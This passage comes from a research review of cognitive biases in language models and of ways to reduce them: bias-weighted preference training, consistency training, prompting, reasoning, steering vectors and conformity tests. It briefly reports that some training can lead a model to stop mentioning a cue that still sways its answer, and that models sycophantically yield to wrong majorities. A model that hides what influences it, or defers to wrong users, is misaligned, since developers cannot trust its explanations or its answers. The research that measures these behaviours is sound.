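where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The rationality parameter, β (beta), describes how reliably people choose the response with the higher score. If the first response is better by 2 points, someone with a β of 1 chooses it 88% of the time, while someone with a β of 0.05 chooses it 52% of the time, which is almost a coin flip.

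Developers normally use the same β for every comparison, which treats people's mistakes as random noise. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a bias pushes most people the same way. Horter and colleagues therefore set β separately for each comparison. A language model acting as a judge estimates D, the probability that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the formula

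β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

converts this into a weight. The threshold θ (theta) is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and a choice with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05. If two responses start with equal scores, the first choice pushes the scores apart about 20 times as hard as the second.

The judge rates the choice rather than the question, so someone who avoids a mistake that most people make keeps nearly full weight. The method therefore keeps the questions on which good judgment is most informative.

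Horter and colleagues tested the method mainly on Malberg and colleagues' dataset, which they call "CogBias", though it is not the benchmark of that name. They constructed the preferences themselves, without human annotators, marking the more biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Mistral-7B gave the least biased answer 42.4% of the time before this training and 67.6% after training with the adjusted β. With β fixed at 1, the three-to-one majority of biased labels almost eliminated that answer, reducing its share to 1.8%.

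On a smaller dataset with only 21 test questions, the adjusted model scored 8.3 points higher than the untrained one, but the difference was not statistically significant. A model trained on this smaller dataset also improved on the larger dataset's anchoring questions, from 37.7% to 44.3%, though its training had included anchoring.

Constructed preferences make the judge's task easier than it would be in practice, because exactly one response in every pair is biased by design. The researchers also helped the judge by checking it on 20 labelled examples for each bias and reversing its verdicts where it was systematically wrong.

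Even so, the results depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. On each of the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the adjusted model gave the least biased answer over 80 percentage points more often than the model trained with a fixed β. On the four biases where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point.

This method therefore needs a judge that can recognise human bias, which gives developers a practical reason to preserve that knowledge in at least one model. But the judge was a separate model, so this doesn't show that the trained model kept the knowledge.

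Understanding people's biases also helps to work out what they want. Horter and colleagues cite Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), who found that modelling people's systematic irrationality can give better inferences about their goals than assuming they are rational. Suppose patients who are told their chance of surviving an operation accept it, and patients who are told their chance of dying refuse it. A system that assumes rational choice would have to infer that the two groups want different things, while one that models framing can attribute the difference to the wording.

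Horter and colleagues tested for only one side effect, a change in accuracy on TruthfulQA. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points, which was not significant. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, so a good score isn't evidence that the model can predict people who hold them.

### Training for consistency

Consistency training needs neither correct answers nor human feedback. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced the method for language models in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* and tried it on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They recorded the model's reasoning and answers to multiple-choice questions, then added a remark to each question suggesting that a randomly chosen option might be right. They trained the model to give its original responses to the questions with these remarks. They also gave a control model the same amount of training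 on its own answers to questions without the remarks.

Chua and colleagues measured how much more often a model chose a wrong option when a cue pointed to it. On question sets that were not in the training data, this figure fell from 23 percentage points to 3 for the trained cue, a reduction of 86%. In the control model it fell to 16. They also tested eight biases that the training had not covered:

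| Untrained bias | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Black square that marked right answers in the examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Judging a bet by its outcome | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
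| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two responses to compare | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training on one cue reduced the bias from other cues by an average of 37%, against 12% in the control model. The reduction varied between cues, and the order of the responses had almost the same effect as before. Chua and colleagues suggest that this order bias is harder to remove because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to ignore.

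Framing poses the same difficulty. A frame is part of the question, so researchers can't delete it and record an unbiased answer. In the closest test that Chua and colleagues ran, they paraphrased each question ten ways. The trained model and the control model both varied slightly more in their answers across the paraphrases than the original model did. An anchor is easier to delete, so the method should suit anchoring better, but none of the nine biases they tested involved a number shown before an estimate.

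Most side effects were small. Accuracy on questions without cues fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as in the control model, and a test of instruction-following showed no loss. The exception was a set of tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistakes, where accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%.

Of the side effects researchers tested, this one is the closest to predicting people. It's still not very close, because copying a mistake already in the prompt is different from foreseeing one. But the result is a reason for caution, since training a model to disregard people's errors seems to have made it worse at reproducing them on request.

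### Ignoring too much

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared Chua's method, which trains the model to keep its outputs constant, with one that trains it to keep its internal activations constant on the text after the cue. They tested both on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

| Model | Measure | Before | Matching outputs | Matching activations |
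|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Wrong suggestions resisted | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Accuracy without suggestions | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Wrong suggestions resisted | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Accuracy without suggestions | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The larger Gemma model improved on both measures, while Gemini, which already resisted most suggestions, had less room to improve and lost a little accuracy. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model might learn to ignore too much of its prompt. This would be especially harmful when predicting people. A visitor's guess about the redwood depends on the anchor, so a model that processes the question as if the anchor were absent can't predict how far the anchor will shift the guess.

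Consistency training also depends on the model answering well when there is no cue. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested it on models that don't. They first made models sycophantic by training them to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems. Consistency training then increased sycophancy by an average of 18.8 points when it matched activations and 10.0 points when it matched outputs, though the result for outputs varied widely between runs. Across all the methods they tried on Llama 3.1 models, the increase was 19.8 points in base models and close to zero in instruction-tuned ones. A bias that is present without any cue, such as an excessive preference for sure things, could therefore persist or grow stronger under this training.

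Another problem is that the recorded response can't mention the cue, because the cue wasn't in the prompt that produced it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that training a model to match outputs can teach it to stop mentioning a cue that still sways it. A developer who relied on the model's explanations would then overestimate how much the training had helped.

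Imran and colleagues propose rewarding the model only for how often it follows the cue. They sample many responses with and without the cue and give each response to the cued prompt a reward of

−(p − p_ref) × (T − p)

where p is the share of responses that choose the suggested option with the cue, p_ref is the share without it, and T is 1 if this response chooses that option and 0 if it doesn't. If p is 40% and p_ref is 5%, a response that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns −0.35 × −0.40 = +0.14. Training pushes the 40% down towards 5%, whatever the model writes about the cue.

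On five biases not used in training, rate matching worked about as well as output matching for Llama 3.1 8B. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, only rate matching lowered the average bias. Rate matching also largely preserved the models' tendency to mention cues.

Rate matching might also work for framing, because the target rate can be the average over several versions of a question instead of the rate on a prompt without a cue. In Tversky and Kahneman's study, 72% of the students chose the certain programme in one frame and 22% in the other, so training would move a model with the same rates towards 47% in both. This would remove the framing effect without deciding which choice is better. However, Imran and colleagues tested rate matching only on cues in multiple-choice questions.

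### Whether the model learns when to trust a cue

Some cues, such as the asking price of a house, are usually worth following. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested whether consistency training preserves the influence of correct cues. The study applied four versions of the method to two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the same training data. Before training, correct and incorrect suggestions each swayed the models more than half the time on questions they got wrong without help. Training reduced the influence of both kinds of suggestion by about the same amount.

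The effect also depended on where the cue appeared. The cue was always at the start of the prompt in training, and two of the four versions removed less than a tenth of the errors when it came at the end. The effect was weaker for five kinds of cue not used in training, and output matching barely changed how often Llama followed them. Chua and colleagues had found better transfer, but they used a larger model that reasoned before answering, and they varied the cue's position and wording. Gupta and colleagues got a broader effect from output matching when they varied the position, though correct cues still lost their influence.

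Using the correct answers to choose the training targets did not solve this problem, because it preserved more of the influence of both correct and wrong cues.

Reinforcement learning may do better. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on questions that came with claims about what most people believe. These cues pointed to the right answer half the time. The model was penalised for following wrong cues but got no extra reward for agreeing with right ones. It became better at resisting misleading cues and kept its performance when the cue was right. It also became more resistant to appeals to authority and to distractions, which were not used in training. Ignoring a cue is not always good reasoning, though, because one that is right half the time carries no information when there are two options but is a useful hint when there are four.

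Training models to avoid social stereotypes, a different kind of bias, has also transferred to some extent. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) report that training reduced kinds of stereotype absent from the training data, but the effects were modest unless the model also revised its answers. To check for side effects, they tested whether reasoning ability changed.

The internal changes that Gupta and colleagues found are mildly encouraging for predicting biased people. Their earlier work had traced cue-following to a few attention heads. After consistency training, resetting these heads to their state without the cue still corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, compared with at most 12% for randomly chosen heads. Training seems to have reduced the cue's influence without removing the mechanism behind it, which a model could in principle use to predict how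 a cue would affect someone else. The trained models' ordinary accuracy fell by at most 5 points on the main test set, but Gupta and colleagues did not ask the models to predict other people's answers.

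## Removing biases without retraining

Retraining changes a model's weights, so any damage it does to the model's knowledge of people may be permanent. Instructions, longer reasoning and activation steering don't change the weights, and a developer can switch them off before asking the model what people would do. However, a model giving advice may need to reason without bias and predict biased people in the same answer, as when it helps a doctor explain an operation.

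### Warning the model

The easiest intervention is to add a sentence to the prompt. *CogBias* compared answers from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B with and without a warning. For judgment questions, for example, the warning was to think carefully and rely only on objective facts.

| Biases | Measure | Change with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment, such as anchoring and sunk costs | Accuracy | −4.4 points |
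| Order of two responses to compare | Position independence | −0.9 points |
| Social stereotypes | Accuracy | +5.9 points |
| Order of options in a survey question | Position independence | +40.5 points |

The large gain in the last row is hard to interpret. The measure is

position independence = 1 − 2 × |share of first options chosen − 0.5|

Without a warning, the models chose the first option about 78% of the time, which gives a score of 0.44. But the prompts with the warning also shuffled the options. Suppose a model always chooses "get better" when asked about living standards, and the original question lists that answer first. Even if the warning has no effect, the model will pick the first option every time before the shuffle and about a third of the time afterwards. The gain of 40.5 points therefore combines the effect of the warning with the effect of shuffling.

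The loss of accuracy on judgment questions is an average over 30 biases, and results varied widely among them. Accuracy here means giving the same answer as without the biasing cue. It rose from 17.7% to 24.3% on framing but fell from 42.8% to 21.8% on hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. One explanation in the paper is that warnings interfere with useful rules of thumb. Accuracy would also fall if the warning changed a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the bias.

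Warnings have done little to reduce anchoring. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 estimation questions. Sixty first ask whether the answer is higher or lower than an anchor, and 40 mention an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about the weight of a pelican. A question counted as anchored if the number shifted the model's answers by a large and statistically significant amount. Telling the model to think carefully raised the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 36.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 40.0% to 43.0% in Qwen2.5 7B. Adding background knowledge raised Llama's share to 50.5%. The best prompt, which had the model set a standard for its own thinking before it answered, lowered Llama's share to 24.7% but not Qwen's, which was 40.8%.

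Kraishan tried a more specific instruction, to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced the shift on all five anchoring items, but only by an average of 1.5% of the scale, about a tenth of its original size. With so few items, the reduction was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

A warning that describes a bias may also backfire, since the models that Yechiam and Tarabeih tested became more loss-averse after reading about loss aversion in people. Another problem with warning models against peer pressure is that the majority is sometimes right.

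### Thinking for longer

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes their choices more rational, using four conditions that consistent choices must meet. One is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Models of various families and sizes met the conditions more often when thinking was switched on.

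Tak and colleagues then studied a small model, Qwen3-4B, in detail. One kind of question offered a choice between $5 for certain and a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. From many such choices they estimated

P(gamble) = logistic(τ × (p × G − S) + b)

where p is the chance of winning the prize G, S is the sure amount, b is a general leaning towards or away from gambling, and τ (tau) measures how sharply the choice depends on the difference in expected value. With thinking on, the model nearly always took whichever option was worth more on average. It also took the stated probabilities close to face value and showed little loss aversion.

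Some of its other choices were less sensible. It would sell an object for less than it would pay for it, the reverse of the endowment effect. It strongly preferred a known 50% chance to an unknown chance with the same expected value. It also required less compensation for longer delays, although the larger Qwen3-8B did not make this mistake.

Kraishan's results are less favourable to reasoning. Kraishan compared reasoning models with matched models that answered directly. Each pair was the same model with thinking on and off for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and two related models for DeepSeek and Qwen. Kraishan measured how far each biasing cue moved the average answer, as a fraction of the answer scale and ignoring direction. The cues moved the reasoning models by 0.031 more (95% confidence interval −0.010 to +0.074). There was no sign that reasoning reduced bias, though a small reduction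 is possible. Except on anchoring, most of the shifts went in the opposite direction to the human bias. The possible mix-up of signs in Kraishan's scoring would not affect the 0.031, which ignores direction.

The two studies set different tasks. Tak and colleagues' gambles state every probability and payoff, so a model that thinks for longer can calculate the answer. In Kraishan's items, a manager has to choose a point on a scale, often with nothing to calculate. According to Kraishan, *The Bias is in the Details* found that two reasoning models resisted framing better than other models but did no better on other biases.

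The two studies also score answers differently. On loss aversion, Kraishan found an average shift of 59% of the scale away from the human direction, and suggests that a model maximising expected value would behave this way. If so, the two versions of these items are not equivalent, and a model can get a large bias score by applying one rule consistently. In that case, if thinking brought a model closer to expected-value choices, Tak and colleagues would count the change as an improvement, while Kraishan would count it as added bias.

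Kraishan's models also did not reason for very long. Claude used an average of 437 to 620 tokens, even when allowed 8,192, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model often exceeded the lowest limit, and averaged between 1,300 and 1,620 tokens. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about much longer reasoning.

Huang and colleagues found that reasoning models were anchored least often, on 22% of questions for Qwen3 and 25% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 27% for GPT-4o and up to 61% for small models. But these models differ in much more than reasoning, and the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o is small. Kraishan's matched pairs are better evidence of how reasoning affects anchoring, although they cover only five anchoring items.

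Tak and colleagues point out a tension between simulating people and making consistent decisions. With thinking on, Qwen3's own choices would poorly predict those of people, who usually ask more to sell a mug than they would pay to buy it. But Tak and colleagues did not ask Qwen3 to predict other people's choices, which it might do well by reasoning about them.

### Reading a bias from activations

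As a network reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something about the prompt from these numbers:

P(biased prompt) = logistic(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, and researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain the information in a simple form.

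The first probes in *CogBias* distinguished prompts that contained only a biasing cue from prompts that also contained a warning. They were over 99% accurate, even at the earliest layer, where the network has barely begun to process meaning. The researchers concluded that the probes were just detecting the warning.

They then put advice of equal length in both prompts, encouraging the model to trust a mental shortcut in one and to question it in the other. On judgment questions, for example, the advice described rules of thumb either as usually efficient and reasonable or as a possible source of systematic errors. Probes on Llama and Qwen distinguished the two kinds of prompt with an average accuracy of 97.8%.

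This result shows that the network's activations encode which advice was in the prompt, but it does not show that the model is biased after one kind of advice and unbiased after the other, because the labels describe the prompts, not the answers. A model whose answers were unaffected by the advice could produce the same result. The probes may also still be detecting wording, since the two kinds of advice use different words. The researchers had taken high accuracy at early layers as a sign that their first probes were detecting surface wording. On judgment biases, the new probes' accuracy averaged 99.8% across 80 layers, so it must have been above 85% at every layer, including the earliest.

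Probes for beliefs have a similar weakness. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that they may detect what is correct, or some other feature that correlates with belief, instead of what the model believes. A probe for bias would be more informative if its labels were based on whether the cue changed the model's answer.

### Steering away from a bias

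Researchers can make a steering vector from the same kind of examples. They average the activations for the biased prompts, subtract the average for the others, and scale the result to length 1. While the model runs, they subtract this vector, v, from its activations:

new activations = h − α × v

The strength, α (alpha), sets the size of the change, and a developer could tune it to aim for a chosen level of bias instead of none. Suppose there are only two activations, which average (3, 1) on biased prompts and (1, 1) on the others. The difference is (2, 0), so v is (1, 0). With α = 1.5, steering changes activations of (2.5, 4) to (1, 4).

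In *CogBias*, steering reduced bias by 26% to 32% at the best settings. The researchers also ran 25 tests of general ability, in areas such as medicine, reasoning and programming. Llama lost less than one percentage point on average, while Qwen lost up to 19. But they generally used weaker steering for the ability tests than for the best results on bias:

| Model and target bias | Strength for best bias result | Strength in ability tests | Change in ability |
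|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, judgment | 2.6 | 0.1 | +0.1 points |
| Llama, order of responses | 3.0 | 0.1 | +0.3 points |
| Llama, stereotypes | 1.7 | 0.1 | −0.9 points |
| Llama, order of options | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 points |
| Qwen, judgment | 3.0 | 2.2 | −19.0 points |
| Qwen, order of responses | 3.0 | 1.8 | −10.8 points |
| Qwen, stereotypes | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 points |
| Qwen, order of options | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.1 points |

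At a steering strength of 0.1, Llama's bias fell by only 5% to 9%. The results therefore do not show that steering can remove over a quarter of Llama's bias with almost no loss of accuracy. A preliminary trial suggests that the loss could be large. On ten very easy questions, such as naming the capital of France, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0 and above.

The choice of vector hardly mattered either. The researchers compared their vectors with 100 random ones at a strength of 1.5. On judgment biases, the learned vector lowered Llama's bias score by 0.121, and random vectors lowered it by 0.111. For Qwen, the random vectors did slightly better. None of the eight comparisons across models and kinds of bias showed a significant difference, and a vector made for one kind of bias worked almost as well on the others. Disturbing the network in any direction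 seems to make its answers depend less on the cue. If the disturbance made a model give the same answer to every question, the model would also show no judgment bias on this measure.

This kind of steering might therefore make a model worse at predicting people while it is switched on, just as it impaired Qwen's general ability. None of the 25 tests measured how well a steered model predicts people.

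Steering is often unreliable even when the vector matters. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 kinds of behaviour in Llama 2 7B. It worked on average, but it moved about a third of individual answers the wrong way, and half of them for some behaviours. It worked best when the differences in activations between paired examples pointed in a similar direction. If anchoring on a price and anchoring on a date changed the activations in different ways, one vector would not suit both.

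Results for framing also vary by model. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) reports that probes could detect framing even when they had not been trained on those frames. Subtracting the matching vectors changed the replies of some models, particularly Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5B, but had little effect on others.

### Adding a human tendency

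Steering can also make a model more like a person. Tak and colleagues induced emotions in Qwen3 either by describing the emotion in the prompt or by adding a vector for it to the activations. When the prompt described even mild fear, the model never gambled. With a fear vector it gambled less, as frightened people do, but still took better odds into account. Sadness makes people less averse to unknown odds. The sadness vector did the same, but the sadness prompt made the model more averse. However, the vectors' effects were smaller and less reliable, and overall the prompts shifted Qwen3's behaviour more strongly in the human direction.

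The model's written reasoning also differed. When prompted, it reasoned calmly about what a frightened person ought to do, but with the vector, its reasoning sounded frightened. Tak and colleagues compare this to the dispute over whether people predict each other by applying a theory or by simulation. The prompted model resembles someone applying a theory of fear, and the steered model resembles someone simulating fear. If the comparison holds, a model could use what it knows about a bias without having the bias, but it might exaggerate the bias's effect.

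### Where anchoring happens in the network

Huang and colleagues looked for anchoring inside Llama 3.1 8B, using ten questions where an anchor had shifted its answer. They corrupted the prompt, then restored the original activations for one token at one layer at a time and measured how much each restoration brought back the original answer. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and not much more than the words naming the subject of the question. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and later reasoning can dilute it.

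That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A network processes every number in its prompt, relevant or not, so activity in the early layers is not enough to distinguish anchoring from ordinary processing. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) studied six open models with a different method, which estimates how much each part of the prompt contributes to an answer's probability. Anchors usually shifted the probabilities in the expected direction, but a larger shift did not necessarily mean that the anchor itself had contributed more.

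Steering in *CogBias* also had its strongest effects in roughly the first 15 of 80 layers, although probes were most accurate around layer 40. Biases may act early, but a simpler explanation could also account for this result: an early disturbance affects every later layer.

### Separating the model's view from other people's

A model that represents a cue's effect on its own judgments separately from the cue's effect on people's judgments could lose the first representation and keep the second. The closest evidence comes from research on false beliefs. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses stories like that of Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A colleague swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. If she doesn't, she still believes the pitcher contains oat milk, while the reader knows it contains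 almond milk.

Zhu and colleagues trained one set of probes to detect whether a statement was true for the reader and another to detect whether Noor, the story's character, would believe it. Many of Mistral-7B's attention heads encoded the reader's view. Most heads held no usable information about the character's view, but probes on a group in the middle layers detected it with over 80% accuracy. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) similarly reports that many heads encoded the character's view in a model that processes video.

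Steering showed that these representations affect answers. Zhu and colleagues shifted the activations towards the state in which the character believes something that the reader knows to be false:

| Model | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unsteered | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random vectors | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
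| DeepSeek-7B, unsteered | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, random vectors | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Unlike in *CogBias*, random vectors made almost no difference. Steering helped Mistral distinguish the two versions of a story. DeepSeek improved on false beliefs but got worse on true ones, and the share of stories it got right in both versions barely changed. Steering may therefore have mostly made it favour one kind of answer. Vectors from these questions also raised Mistral's accuracy from 30% to 40% in predicting what a character with a false belief would do.

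A model's representation of other people's beliefs seems more fragile than its representation of its own. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), irrelevant details of the prompt change how a model represents other people's beliefs, while its own view as the reader stays fairly stable. An intervention that disturbs the whole network might therefore damage the representation of other people's beliefs first.

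Emotions provide another example of separate representations. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the present speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. The separation is between the two parties to a conversation, not between Claude and people in general.

Findings about beliefs and emotions may not extend to biases. Noor is wrong because she lacks a fact, but a museum visitor who guesses too high after seeing 1,200 feet has the same information as one who ignores the number. Zhu and colleagues also defined the reader's view as whatever was true in the story, so their probes may detect truth rather than the model's own belief.

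Researchers could directly test whether a model represents its own bias separately from people's. They would ask it both redwood questions, about its own estimate and about people's guesses, but for an unfamiliar quantity. They would then find a vector that predicts how far the anchor moves the model's own estimate, subtract it, and repeat both questions. If the model then showed less anchoring and also predicted less in people, it might be using one representation for both. Alternatively, the steering might have damaged the model more generally, and a comparison with random vectors would help to reveal this.

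## Social proof and the cost of resisting a majority

Other people's answers are evidence, unlike the number on a wheel of fortune, which a model loses nothing by ignoring when it estimates how many UN members are African. A model that ignored every majority would not give up its right answers when the majority was wrong, but it would also miss chances to correct its own mistakes.

### How much a majority should count

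Suppose a model is 60% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question, and four peers, each right 70% of the time, all give the other answer. If the peers judged independently, the probability that all four would be wrong is 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, and the probability that all four would be right is 0.7⁴ = 0.2401. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is right is

(0.6 × 0.0081) ÷ (0.6 × 0.0081 + 0.4 × 0.2401) ≈ 5%

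If one peer judged and the other three copied, the four answers are worth only one, and the chance is

(0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 39%

The model should switch whether its peers are independent or copiers. If it had started out 80% sure, its answer would have a 12% chance of being right against independent peers and a 63% chance against copiers, so it should switch only if the peers are independent.

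How readily a model should yield to its peers therefore depends on its confidence in its answer and on the peers' accuracy and independence. Many conformity tests give the model no information about the peers' accuracy or independence. They also count every switch away from a right answer as a failure, although the model isn't told that the experimenters scripted the peers to be wrong.

### Tests with scripted peers

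*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice questions that models answer under five protocols. In the Raw protocol, the model answers alone. In the Correct Guidance protocol, six other agents all give the right answer before the model responds, and in Wrong Guidance they all give the same wrong answer. In the Trust protocol, the agents answer correctly for several rounds and then wrongly in the last, and in the Doubt protocol they do the reverse.

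| Model | Mistakes corrected, Correct Guidance | Right answers lost, Wrong Guidance | Right answers lost, Trust | Right answers lost, Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 98.7% | 95.3% | 79.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 56.1% | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.9% | 61.1% | 54.6% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.9% | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |

The larger models gave up fewer right answers when their peers were wrong, but they also accepted fewer corrections. The Doubt column counts right answers that a model gave up even though its peers now agreed with it. Weng and colleagues include these in their conformity rate, but rejecting a group because it was wrong before is closer to the opposite.

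Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, compared the effects of wrong and right peers more directly in four small models. Compared with a split panel, six wrong peers raised the share of right answers abandoned by 47.3 points (from 15.6% to 62.9%), while six right peers raised the share of mistakes corrected by only 18.8 points (from 32.7% to 51.5%). But the split panel already favoured the right answer, since three members gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong one. This makes the harm from wrong peers look larger and the help from right peers look smaller. Qu and colleagues add that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder.

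### Conformity without a speaker

When a prompt shows six peers giving the same wrong answer, a model could be responding to the group or to the repeated answer. To separate the two, Hu and Qu (2026) removed the speakers in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. Six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered a question, read some inserted text and answered again. The wrong answer in the text was always the one to which the model had given the second-highest probability, behind the right answer.

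| Inserted text | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| "The answer is B", six times, no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same lines from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| Conversational remarks from named people | 66.8% |
| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the apparent conformity remained when the statements were not attributed to any speaker. Models may have been treating the bare statement as evidence, which would not be unreasonable. But in a further test, two of the models still abandoned 52.0% of their right answers when the lines were labelled as an unrelated random string, compared with 97.0% without a label. This remaining effect is hard to defend as good reasoning, because a random string is irrelevant to the answer.

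The models were also bad at weighing independent opinions. One unattributed line overturned 91.6% of correct answers, while six speakers with different names overturned 62.7%. The unattributed line overturned fewer (74.7%) when it was repeated six times, so the models were not simply counting repetitions.

Who is speaking can still affect a model's answer. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that attributing a belief to human experts, friends or other models can outweigh the information in the belief itself. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), four of six models conformed more when participants were named than when they were anonymous, and five conformed more when the prompt mentioned evaluation. This resembles Asch's subjects who conformed without being persuaded, though it does not show that a model feels any pressure.

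### The newest models

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, October 2026) tested six current models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The test used ten sentences with a missing word, such as one about the "______ destruction of the rainforest". Each model filled each blank 100 times, which showed how often it used each word. The model then chose repeatedly between pairs of words, first alone and then after one, two, five or ten supposed participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

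When the model often used both words, one participant raised how often it chose the less popular word by an average of 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. With ten participants, the model shifted 30 points towards a word it had never used but that was close in meaning to its favourite, 24 points towards a moderately close one, and not at all towards words far in meaning. As with Asch's subjects, the effect levelled off as the group grew, changing little between five participants and ten.

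These results suggest that a majority moves the newest models mainly between answers they already rate as plausible. That is sensible when several words fit a blank and the only other evidence is what other people chose. The models resisted the majority when it chose words far in meaning, which are the closest match to the plainly wrong lines in Asch's experiment. But the test used only ten sentences of one type, and it didn't measure whether following the majority makes answers better or worse.

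### Resistance and receptivity

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured both sides of the problem in 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion weights. Each model first answered every question alone, then again after reading that four other AI assistants agreed on a different answer. Two scores describe the result:

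- Resistance is the share of initially right answers that the model keeps when all the peers give the same wrong answer.
- Receptivity is the share of initially wrong answers that the model changes to the right one when all the peers give it.

| Question set | Right answers switched to the peers' wrong one | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge, multiple-choice) | 22.8% | 75.3% | 59.1% |
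| GPQA (difficult science, multiple-choice) | 54.8% | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall, no options) | 71.0% | 20.0% | 95.1% |

The rest of the initially right answers changed to other wrong answers or refusals. Models varied widely around the averages. On MMLU, Yi-1.5-34B switched to the peers' answer 1.8% of the time, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite did so 83.7% of the time. More accurate models conformed less on the two multiple-choice sets, but size made no difference, whereas in BenchForm larger models were more independent.

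The 71.0% is less alarming given that the models answered only 9.4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly on their own. A model that is wrong on most questions should usually defer to its peers, but resistance is measured only on questions where its own answer turned out to be right. Some of the models' correct multiple-choice answers were also lucky guesses. When Hussain and Nielbo counted only the answers that the models had kept against one wrong peer, four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of them on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

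The peers' wording mattered less than their number. On MMLU, one wrong peer overturned 11.2% of right answers, while four who simply stated the answer overturned 22.8%. The rate was lower, at 18.6%, when the four claimed to be absolutely certain. It rose to 24.9% when they added that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation". Hussain and Nielbo conclude that models treat a stated reason as evidence, but the reason given here contains no information about the question.

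### Why the instructions trade one for the other

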